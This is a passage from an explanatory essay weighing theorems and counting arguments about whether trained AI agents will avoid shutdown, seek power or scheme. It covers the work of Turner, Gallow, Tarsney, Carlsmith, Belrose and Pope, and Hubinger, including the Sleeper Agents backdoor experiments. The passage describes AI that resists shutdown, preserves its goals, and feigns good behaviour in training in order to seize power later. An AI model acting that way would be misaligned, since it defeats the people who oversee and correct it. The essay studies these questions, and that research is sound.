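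There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the off state and the three rooms. "Stop" is optimal only when the off state gets the 4, which leaves 3! = 6 ways to assign the others. "Continue" is optimal in the remaining 18. The table gives the corresponding counts for other sets of rewards.

| Rewards to assign | Different assignments | Only "stop" is optimal | Only "continue" is optimal | Both are optimal |
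|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At least as many reward assignments make only "continue" optimal as make only "stop" optimal. If an assignment makes only "stop" optimal, swapping the rewards of the off state and room A gives room A the highest reward, so only "continue" is then optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each assignment that makes only "stop" optimal has its own counterpart that makes only "continue" optimal.

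This is also what "most" means in the theorem. Turner and colleagues call the set of all permuted versions of a reward function its orbit. Most reward functions favour action a over action b if, within every orbit,

(number for which a is optimal and b is not) ≥ (number for which b is optimal and a is not).

The theorem therefore compares reward functions only with their own permuted versions, and does not measure what share of all conceivable goals favour power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some members may be more likely in practice.

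Igel and Toussaint found the same symmetry behind the no-free-lunch theorem for search, where giving equal weight to every reshuffling of the scores makes all search methods perform equally well on average. Here equal weights produce a bias, because only one final state can be reached after pressing one button, while three can be reached after pressing the other.

In general, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour action a over action b when the possibilities that a opens up include a relabelled copy of those that b opens up, and the agent cannot reach either set some other way. Any state in which the agent can stay counts as a copy of a single off state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player immediately if he goes left, while other directions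 keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour not going left, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real score.

For the same reason, most reward functions also favour not standing for ever on one particular spot in a room. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that prefers to end up anywhere else has to avoid entering it.

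The paper defines the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, and E is an average over reward functions. Power is thus the ability to do well on whatever goal comes up. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. More power in this sense does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one example from the paper, an action leads to a power of 3/4 and its alternative to 2/3, but the alternative is optimal twice as often.

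### What a trained network would have to satisfy

The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal in complicated environments. This limitation matters less because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with the weaker condition that a decision-maker is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to others. The paper applies the result to a range of decision-makers, including agents that learn by exploring the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Ordinary training seems to meet this condition, since developers can train the same architecture to do many different things, but the condition does not determine which of those things a particular system will learn to do.

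The theorem also requires a finite, fully observable environment with the right symmetry. The real world does not strictly meet these conditions, though shutdown plausibly closes off more possibilities than it opens. It is harder to say how the possibilities should be counted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has five states in the two-button game, the highest of the eight rewards falls inside it for five-eighths of the assignments, so most reward functions now favour "stop".

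A defender of the theorem could say that a sensible agent would value all this sheep-counting about equally, so Dreamland should count as one state. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the argument from counting states. The prediction then depends on what agents are likely to value. The principle of indifference has the same weakness, because its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

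The theorem gives equal weight to every permutation of a reward function, and this is the assumption that trained networks most clearly fail to meet. Developers choose training data and rewards for a purpose, and networks have an inductive bias. Permuting a reward function also tends to destroy its structure. "One point for every state with a clean floor" is a simple goal, but most of its permutations give points to an arbitrary list of states. A learner biased towards simplicity would weight these versions very differently, and without knowing the weights we cannot tell whether the bias makes avoiding shutdown more or less likely.

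Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the values describes someone who prefers robbery, but this does not show that the person could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most permutations of the values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

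Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also said their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Turner's later criticism

Turner has since become much more critical of this use of the theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner describes having "misdirected thousands of hours" proving them and lists both papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

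Part of the criticism is about the word "reward", which in the theorem means the function that the agent maximizes. In modern reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters. A network trained this way need not have reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to like walking to heel for its own sake. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to networks trained with a reward function.

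Turner disputes the prediction that language models will become dangerous agents after ordinary pretraining and a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. The memo explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about very long training in rich environments that rewards a system for outcomes, Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, since a system trained to act as an agent may well become one. The concern in that case comes from what the training rewards, not from how many goals would favour power.

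### An extension to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent a goal consistent with the rewards it received, so they compare only goals that fit the training data. They then ask what the agent will do in a new situation where it can avoid shutdown.

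The proof again uses a swap. Consider a goal that gives 10 points for shutting down and 0.05 points for each step in a particular room. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can stay in the room indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the room forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 points, so the agent prefers to shut down. Now swap the two rewards. Staying in the room is worth 1,000 points and shutting down is worth 0.05, so the agent avoids shutdown. If the agent never shut down or entered the room in training, both goals fit the training data equally well.

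This is an improvement because it replaces the set of all reward functions with the set that training leaves open. It still needs weights on that set, and those depend on the learner's inductive bias. Networks trained on digits and vehicles consistently learned the same one of two rules that fit equally well, and a network might likewise be much more likely to learn one of two goals related by a swap. The example also requires that shutdown never occurred in training. If developers included shutdown and rewarded the agent for accepting it, swapping the reward for shutdown would change the training reward, and this form of the argument would no longer apply.

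### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what follows. Gallow first points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would require them to give up too much and would probably fail.

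In Gallow's model, an agent called Sia assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. We draw each number independently at random, from a distribution that is symmetric around a mean shared by all the possible worlds. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings power or resources. Gallow finds three biases, but only in more complicated decisions.

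One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with a certain result is a single random number, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average of several, which is less likely to be extreme and so less likely to be the highest. The effect can be modest. In an example with three acts, the probabilities of having the highest value are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance, and thinks self-improvement may leave more to chance.

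Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes a and b, and changing its desires would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize it now prefers. It therefore compares the larger of two random numbers with a third, and if all three come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general claim behind this case, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

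The bias closest to Turner's theorem is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If the values of the ten prizes come from the same distribution, today's prize has only a 1/10 chance of being the best, so Sia waits nine times out of ten.

Keeping options open can mean risking death, however. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play. Gallow also doubts that a world without people would offer Sia more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make.

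Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. A bias can make an outcome more likely than some alternative without making it likely. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

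The model's independence condition is a serious weakness. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million paperclips almost as much as a world with a million and one. Under Gallow's condition, knowing one value gives no information about the other. Nearly all desires drawn this way would be patternless, like the target functions that make up most of Wolpert's average. This weakens arguments that random desires lead to safety as much as arguments that they lead to catastrophe.

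### Tarsney on when power is predictable

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the convergence thesis under weaker conditions on the random draw of values. The paper assumes that swapping values between outcomes doesn't change the probability of the draw, that every region of possible values has positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. The values of different outcomes need not be independent.

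Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, at least roughly, because a destroyed agent gets one fixed lottery and a surviving agent could get much the same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

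Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "shield" lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected value with the shield | Expected value with the boost |
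|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the shield, and one that is hard to please wants the boost. A random agent's more likely choice depends on how common each type is, and assigning equal probability to permuted values does not determine that.

The ranking problem matters less when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near-certainty would do almost as well as possible by its own standards, whatever they were. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It would be much less useful in a world where many agents limit one another's power and seeking power requires sacrifices, as is the case for people now.

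Tarsney also answers the objection that "more likely" does not mean "likely". If the first superintelligent agent had a 50% chance of seeking power, that would be more than enough to worry about. But the argument still does not show that an agent that seeks power will harm people. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping that another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

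Thorstad's 2026 paper points out the same gap. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. The paper replies to Turner's theorem and to informal arguments. It is compatible with Tarsney's results, since Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

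### From random goals to trained goals

The theorems show that an agent with no instinct for power can still have a reason to keep its options open, which refutes the reassuring argument that only a creature with human-like instincts would resist shutdown. They also give a starting estimate to someone who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from, if that person accepts weighting the reward functions equally.

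Developers know much more than that about a system they have trained, and this knowledge can raise or lower the estimate. In the two-button game with distinct rewards, "stop" is optimal for a quarter of the permuted rewards. The share could be close to 100% if developers trained agents to press "stop" on request and that behaviour generalised to new situations, or close to zero if they trained agents only to reach room A.

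We can also reason about a particular goal without counting any others. An AI that wants a company to grow for the next ten years has an obvious reason to stay switched on. By contrast, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Whether an agent has reason to keep power thus depends more on how far into the future its goal reaches, and what else it cares about, than on how many other goals it might have had.

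Thorstad offers informal evidence about the values of trained models. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize a limit that nobody had written into the goal. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting in the world, if crossing such a limit would help it finish its task.

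## The counting argument that training will produce schemers

Turner's theorem covers every reward function an agent might have had, while the counting argument for expecting schemers covers only models that would do well in training. Its conclusion is that most of these models, or at least a worrying number, would be doing well in order to gain power later.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the underlying problem in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). They considered trained networks that search possible plans for the ones that score highest on an objective represented inside the network. Developers choose the training objective, but gradient descent produces the inner one, which could be any objective that led to good results in training. Inner alignment is the match between these two objectives. Outer alignment is the separate problem of whether the training objective captures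 what the developers want.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines one way inner alignment could fail. He defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and aims for high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In the most common version, the model expects training to change its goals if it performs badly, so it performs well to protect them until it can act on them. A chatbot that flatters its raters only because it wants high ratings is deceptive but not a schemer.

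Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long, varied real-world tasks.

### The strict counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would score highly.

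| Kind of model | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | gold coins during the episode |
| Misgeneralized model that is not aiming at reward | something that closely tracks gold coins, such as opening the chests that hold them |
| Reward seeker | the reward for the episode |
| Schemer | almost anything beyond the episode that power would help it get |

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument has four steps.

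1. Models of the first three kinds need fairly specific goals to score highly.
2. If scheming is a good way to gain power, schemers can have a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, SGD will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Step 2 depends on scheming being worthwhile, and Carlsmith is unsure that it is. Training keeps adjusting a model even while it schemes. Since every schemer's goal calls for the same good behaviour in training, nothing in training preserves a particular goal, and the model's goal may drift. The model may also never gain enough power to justify the effort. In other versions of the story, the goals need not survive, for example because AIs with different goals help one another. Some of these versions work only for models with much more specific goals, which weakens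 step 2.

Step 3 uses "more" loosely, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The set of possible goals seems infinite and has no agreed boundaries, so comparing the sizes of its parts requires a measure, a rule for how much each part counts.

Carlsmith also hesitates over the move from step 3 to step 4. The natural justification assumes that SGD is equally likely to produce any individual high-scoring model, but the four kinds of model differ in ways that could affect what SGD produces. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and he ate at one of these. Giving every restaurant equal weight makes Chinese food 91% likely, while giving each cuisine equal weight makes it 50% likely. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, both figures are too high.

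Training may easily overcome even a huge numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ such goals for every non-schemer goal that performs well in training. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, selecting a non-schemer takes only 100 extra steps, while training a very large model may take more than a million.

This helps only if something in training favours non-schemers. Carlsmith expects that something will, because a schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to defect, and this extra reasoning may reduce its performance.

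### The hazy counting argument

Carlsmith finds the version he calls the hazy counting argument most persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training will avoid it.

In Carlsmith's argument, the number of goals that would lead a model to scheme affects how much weight scheming deserves, but doesn't determine its probability. For comparison, a model could also do what training rewards because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility significant weight by default, because only one odd goal leads to it, while a great many goals lead to scheming.

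Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like it split into parts that people can examine separately. He also suspects that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because people around him take it seriously. His 25% estimate is therefore a judgement based on many considerations rather than the result of counting goals.

### A parody about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on the AI Optimists blog. They begin with a parody, which concludes that SGD should produce a network that overfits, or memorizes its training data without learning the pattern. The parody's premise is that there are "more" networks that overfit, because a network has to implement a fairly specific function to generalize beyond its training data, while one that overfits can do almost anything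 on other inputs.

Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers, from work by Caballero and colleagues (2022). There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of possible functions from problems to answers is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The training data contained 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions match the answers to all of them. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about one in 20,000 unseen problems right. Roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of them would get more than half of the unseen problems right, but trained networks do generalize to new problems.

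The counting argument for overfitting also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but in practice they usually generalize better. Its defenders can't reply that networks are unable to represent functions that generalize badly, because Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks represented such functions.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference. They argue that coins and dice fit the principle only because people make them that way. Even for a die, the principle fails if we apply it to every orientation in which the die could come to rest, since dice almost never land balanced on a corner. And if we apply it to just two possibilities, "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%. They conclude that even if one kind of network is more numerous, we can't infer that SGD will probably produce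 that kind.

This is a decisive objection to the strict argument, but Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that version. The essay also parodies the hazy version, giving overfitting substantial weight because there are many ways to overfit. Carlsmith replied that this would have been a reasonable view, though wrong, for someone who knew nothing about how networks behave. The fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also tends to prevent scheming. Similarly, learning that Bob went golfing last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, tells us little about where he eats.

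The addition result may not carry over to schemers. The addition network was tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on, so a simple rule that gave mostly wrong answers would almost certainly have failed on some of the 992 training problems. A schemer misbehaves only when it has a real chance of gaining power, and that situation may never occur in training. A single simple condition could then determine when it misbehaves and still fit all the training data.

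Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give each resident a low and roughly equal probability, even though the murderer wasn't picked by a random draw. Critics of counting arguments need to explain why spreading probability works here but doesn't support worries about scheming.

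### Belrose and Pope's case for 0.1% or less

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason for a high estimate, but it can't justify a figure that low. Someone who doesn't know what SGD favours has no reason to be 99.9% confident that scheming won't emerge. That confidence requires positive evidence about inductive bias, which the essay gives only briefly.

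One piece of this evidence is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which the long chains of reasoning needed for scheming would be hard to implement. Another is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it could get away with misbehaving.

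Both points count against scheming to some extent. But replacing the word "summarize" with "translate" in a request changes nearly everything a chatbot writes, so the second bias doesn't prevent large responses to small cues when training rewards them. Models can also write out their reasoning over many steps, so the depth of a single pass through the network limits them less. Carlsmith responds to arguments of this type that a schemer is consistent in one respect, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

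The two estimates also cover different systems. Carlsmith's 25% applies only to models that pursue goals coherently and understand their situation, while Belrose and Pope's figure applies to future AI systems in general. If only models of Carlsmith's kind could scheme, they would have to make up 0.4% of future systems for the two figures to agree (0.25 × 0.004 = 0.001). That is a very low share for an industry trying to build capable agents, so most of the disagreement remains.

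### Whether goals are separable parts

A defender of the counting argument could treat goals differently from the functions in the parody. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that the principle of indifference applies only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could be indifferent among goals without being indifferent among behaviours, and the parody would no longer be a fair comparison.

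This defence fits a picture in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that achieves whatever goal the slot contains. Carlsmith describes this picture but doesn't assume it. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism". They favour "goal reductionism", on which a model learns many habits for different contexts, and talk of its goal summarizes those habits. They add that a fully separate engine would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information useful for goals the model doesn't have and couldn't take shortcuts suited to the one it does.

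Even an explicit inner objective might not govern what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As N grows, the system picks odd plans that happen to get a very low estimate, rather than cunning schemes to prevent lawsuits. One example is a plan to have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

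That seems right for this planner, whose classifier has learned only which features of past plans were associated with lawsuits. The example is less persuasive for a system that can predict the consequences of a new plan, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that real inner searches would differ from their simplified one.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about frogs. In a pond where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection seems unable to favour one over the other. Fodor considered this a problem for the theory of natural selection. They reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that evolution and SGD only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a creature or system is likely to meet.

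However, if someone rolls black pellets past the frog, it either snaps at them or it doesn't, whether or not it has a precise goal. We can likewise state the worry about schemers entirely in terms of behaviour, by asking what a model will do when it first has a chance to take power. Reductionism about goals doesn't answer that question.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, a person books a flight because they want to go to New York and know that the flight would get them there. Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for models that have goals only in a loose sense. Belrose and Pope don't deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The two sides still disagree about how closely capable models will resemble the person booking the flight.

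### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objects that the parody counts functions rather than the programs that compute them. Far more programs compute a simple function than a complicated one, because a simple function needs only a short program, and the leftover bits can take any value without changing the result.

Suppose we choose a program's bits with coin flips. A particular string of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), whatever bits follow it. Say a general program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorizes has to store the 992 training answers, which take up about 14,200 bits at log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14.3 bits each. It can do anything on the other problems, but that freedom doesn't make the stored answers more likely to come up. The addition program is therefore roughly 2^13,000 times as likely as all the memorizing programs together, so a count over programs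 correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

Hubinger then applies the same method to scheming. He supposes a model consists of a description of the world, a search procedure and an objective, and that the first two take the same number of bits in an aligned model and a deceptive one. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A deceptive model needs *l* bits to specify that it has some long-term objective, and *b* more to specify which one. Hubinger grants for the sake of argument that *a* < *l* + *b*, so the aligned objective is simpler than any particular deceptive one, but he assumes that *l* < *a*.

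For example, suppose a = 30, l = 20 and b = 25, and every way of filling in the last 25 bits gives a workable long-term goal.

| Objective | Bits for each | Probability of each | Number of objectives | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30 | 2^(−30) | 1 | 2^(−30), about one in a billion |
| Deceptive | 45 | 2^(−45) | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 2^(−20), about one in a million |

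The aligned objective is about 33,000 times as likely as any single deceptive one, but the deceptive ones together are 1,024 times as likely as it is. On this argument, the simplicity bias that makes networks generalize doesn't rule out scheming. Hubinger goes further and takes the absence of overfitting as his reason to think deception likely. A learner that finds simple strategies for fitting a lot of data might find scheming, which is one such strategy.

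### What the count adds to simplicity

A reviewer of the essay later asked what counting hypotheses adds once they have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The number of wrong hypotheses matters little when most of them are very improbable.

In Hubinger's calculation, counting has a definite but limited role. The combined probability of the deceptive objectives is

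2^b × 2^(−(l + b)) = 2^(−l),

so b cancels out. Without the count, we would compare the aligned objective with the best single deceptive one, and the aligned objective would win by 30 bits to 45. With it, we compare a with l. But once we do that, the number of deceptive goals no longer matters. Whether there are 32 of them or 2^5,000, the ratio of deceptive to aligned is 2^(a − l). If l were 35 instead of 20, the aligned objective would be 32 times as likely, however many deceptive goals there were.

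The argument therefore depends on l being smaller than a, which is a claim about simplicity. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger uses a specific measure, the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm, but no one has measured l or a in a trained network.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the difference to be small. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty, human values and reward in detail whether or not it schemes, so the only saving is in how its motivation refers to a concept it already has. But each bit saved doubles the odds, so even a small saving could matter if nothing offset it.

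Hubinger describes his three-part model as not very realistic, and it assumes the separate objective that Belrose and Pope reject. The answer from their side was that neural networks don't resemble random computer programs, so results about one don't necessarily apply to the other. Hubinger replied that he meant his calculation only to show how to count without making a logical mistake. He agreed that applying theories of inductive bias to real systems is fraught, but thought that dropping the mathematics would make it worse.

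Pope had earlier objected to counting goals, arguing that what matters is how much a behaviour constrains a network's parameters. By analogy, the many possible llamas don't make it likely that image generators draw a llama in their early layers and then delete it. Drawing any llama requires many parameters to have suitable values, while in a network that draws none, those parameters can take almost any values. On this view, having a hidden goal and reasoning from it to good behaviour is a similarly unnecessary step.

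Hubinger replied that the step might be needed, because working out what training rewards is hard and a long-term goal might be the easiest way for a model to do it. A model that aims at high scores would need a detailed specification of what counts as doing well. Who is right depends on how much of the reasoning a capable model would do anyway.

### Byrnes on assuming a capable planner

The researcher Steven Byrnes defended the counting argument by separating the question of whether a network can plan far ahead and deceive people from the question of whether a network with those abilities would scheme. Most possible networks lack those abilities, so counting is evidence against a network having them. But people worried about scheming are asking about AI in which training has already produced the abilities, however improbable they were at the start.

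Byrnes argues that almost any goal fits the training data if the AI is that kind of planner and understands its situation. For example, an AI that wants to maximize the amount of blackness in the world does best by giving correct answers during training and pursuing blackness later. The instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever bits happen to come next, is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". Byrnes therefore regards counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument.

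This is the best reason to think the comparison with overfitting is incomplete. The addition data ruled out nearly every simple rule except addition, but if Byrnes is right, training data rule out hardly any of a capable planner's possible goals.

But his conclusion depends on more than the model's ability to scheme. A model that can deceive may not reason from a distant goal every time it answers a question, just as a person who could cheat in an exam may never think about it. Developers also train a model long before it can plan well, and it may form its goals in that period. Carlsmith points out that until a model understands its situation, training penalizes any goal extending beyond the episode if that goal leads the model to sacrifice reward. The model may therefore have goals that give it no reason to scheme by the time it is able to.

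Carlsmith also describes ways the order of events in training could make scheming more likely. A model might acquire a long-term goal early because the goal happens to produce good results, then start scheming once it understands its training. Or SGD might turn a model that can already plan into a schemer because that is the easiest way to improve its score. The second route requires a series of small changes that each increase reward, and such a series may not exist. Both stories gain some plausibility from the wide range of goals that lead to scheming, but neither assumes that SGD selects among those goals at random.

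### Adding a cost for computation

Hubinger's coin-flip calculation depends only on a program's length. A short program that runs for a century gets the same weight as one of the same length that finishes at once. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A prior that also penalizes computation would therefore count against schemers.

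How much the extra computation counts against schemers depends on the penalty. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. A prior with a stronger penalty might add one bit for every extra 1% of computation. Take the 10-bit advantage from the example above, and suppose that scheming requires 20% more computation.

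| Prior | Penalty for 20% more computation | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Description length only | none | 1,024 to 1 for the schemer |
| One bit per doubling | 0.26 bits | about 850 to 1 for the schemer |
| One bit per extra 1% | 20 bits | 1,024 to 1 against the schemer |

With Levin's penalty, the schemer would keep some advantage until it needed 1,024 times as much computation, but with the harsher penalty it would lose its advantage once it needed 10% more computation.

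It isn't obvious which of these is closest to a real network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so extra reasoning within one pass uses capacity that could have gone towards the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal. He also suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage, for example by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

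Hubinger is less optimistic. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, he said that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood, so he analysed two scenarios he found plausible. In one, the final model depends heavily on the path training takes, and in the other it does not. A summary of the talk, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, gives his view that deceptive models are simpler but slower than aligned ones, and that biasing training towards less computation would make models uncompetitive. This objection concerns whether developers would accept such a bias, but they may not need to add one if ordinary training already penalizes wasted reasoning.

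### Bertrand's problem applied to AI goals

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's chord problem to AI. It argued that a "random" goal, like a random chord of a circle, is poorly defined until someone specifies the process that produces it. The apparent share of dangerous goals depends on how we list an AI's possible goals.

A commenter replied that the same problem arises in choosing how to describe the space of possible minds. There may be many ways to describe it, but almost none give a large share to minds that value human happiness. Making friendly AI likely would require adding a lot of very specific information to the probability distribution.

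The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, which is fair. Saying that "almost none" of the possible distributions favour friendly minds requires weighting the distributions, and those weights need a justification too, as they did when Wolpert counted priors. The author also gave the example that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce one with legs. Yet most animals that intelligent have legs, because evolution doesn't sample sequences at random.

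The commenter's second point is that friendliness to humans is a specific property, so something specific has to produce it. This point is stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on counting distributions. But training supplies specific information through enormous quantities of human writing and many rounds of feedback. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments that ignore this to creationist calculations of the odds that a protein would assemble itself by chance.

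The commenter largely agreed that the details of training matter most, and gave made-up odds as an illustration. A random network that happened to be superintelligent would have one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly. Training on text would raise this to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The initial count barely affects the final figure, which depends on how much one thinks each stage of training achieves.

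### What would separate the two sides

Carlsmith and his critics agree on more than one would expect from their estimates. He has said that the merits of counting arguments would matter much less if there were good evidence about SGD's inductive biases, and he would prefer to examine that evidence directly.

The 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments tested whether safety training would remove deceptive reasoning that was already present in a model. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. Hubinger reported that the deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones, and called this by far the strongest evidence then available on whether training would remove deception. A critic answered that reasoning that researchers had trained in directly might be much harder to remove than reasoning a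 model had worked out from a goal of its own. The experiments also don't test whether such reasoning would arise in the first place.

Researchers could test Hubinger's assumption that l < a more directly by comparing two models that perform equally well. One would be trained to pursue the intended goal, and the other to reason towards the same behaviour from an unrelated long-term goal. Researchers could measure how much performance the second model loses when computation is scarce, and estimate the volume of parameter space around each model, as Scherlis and Belrose did for other networks. If the model with the unrelated goal occupied much less volume and lost performance quickly, that would support Pope's comparison with llamas. If it occupied as much volume or more, Hubinger's argument would no longer rest on an analogy with computer programs.

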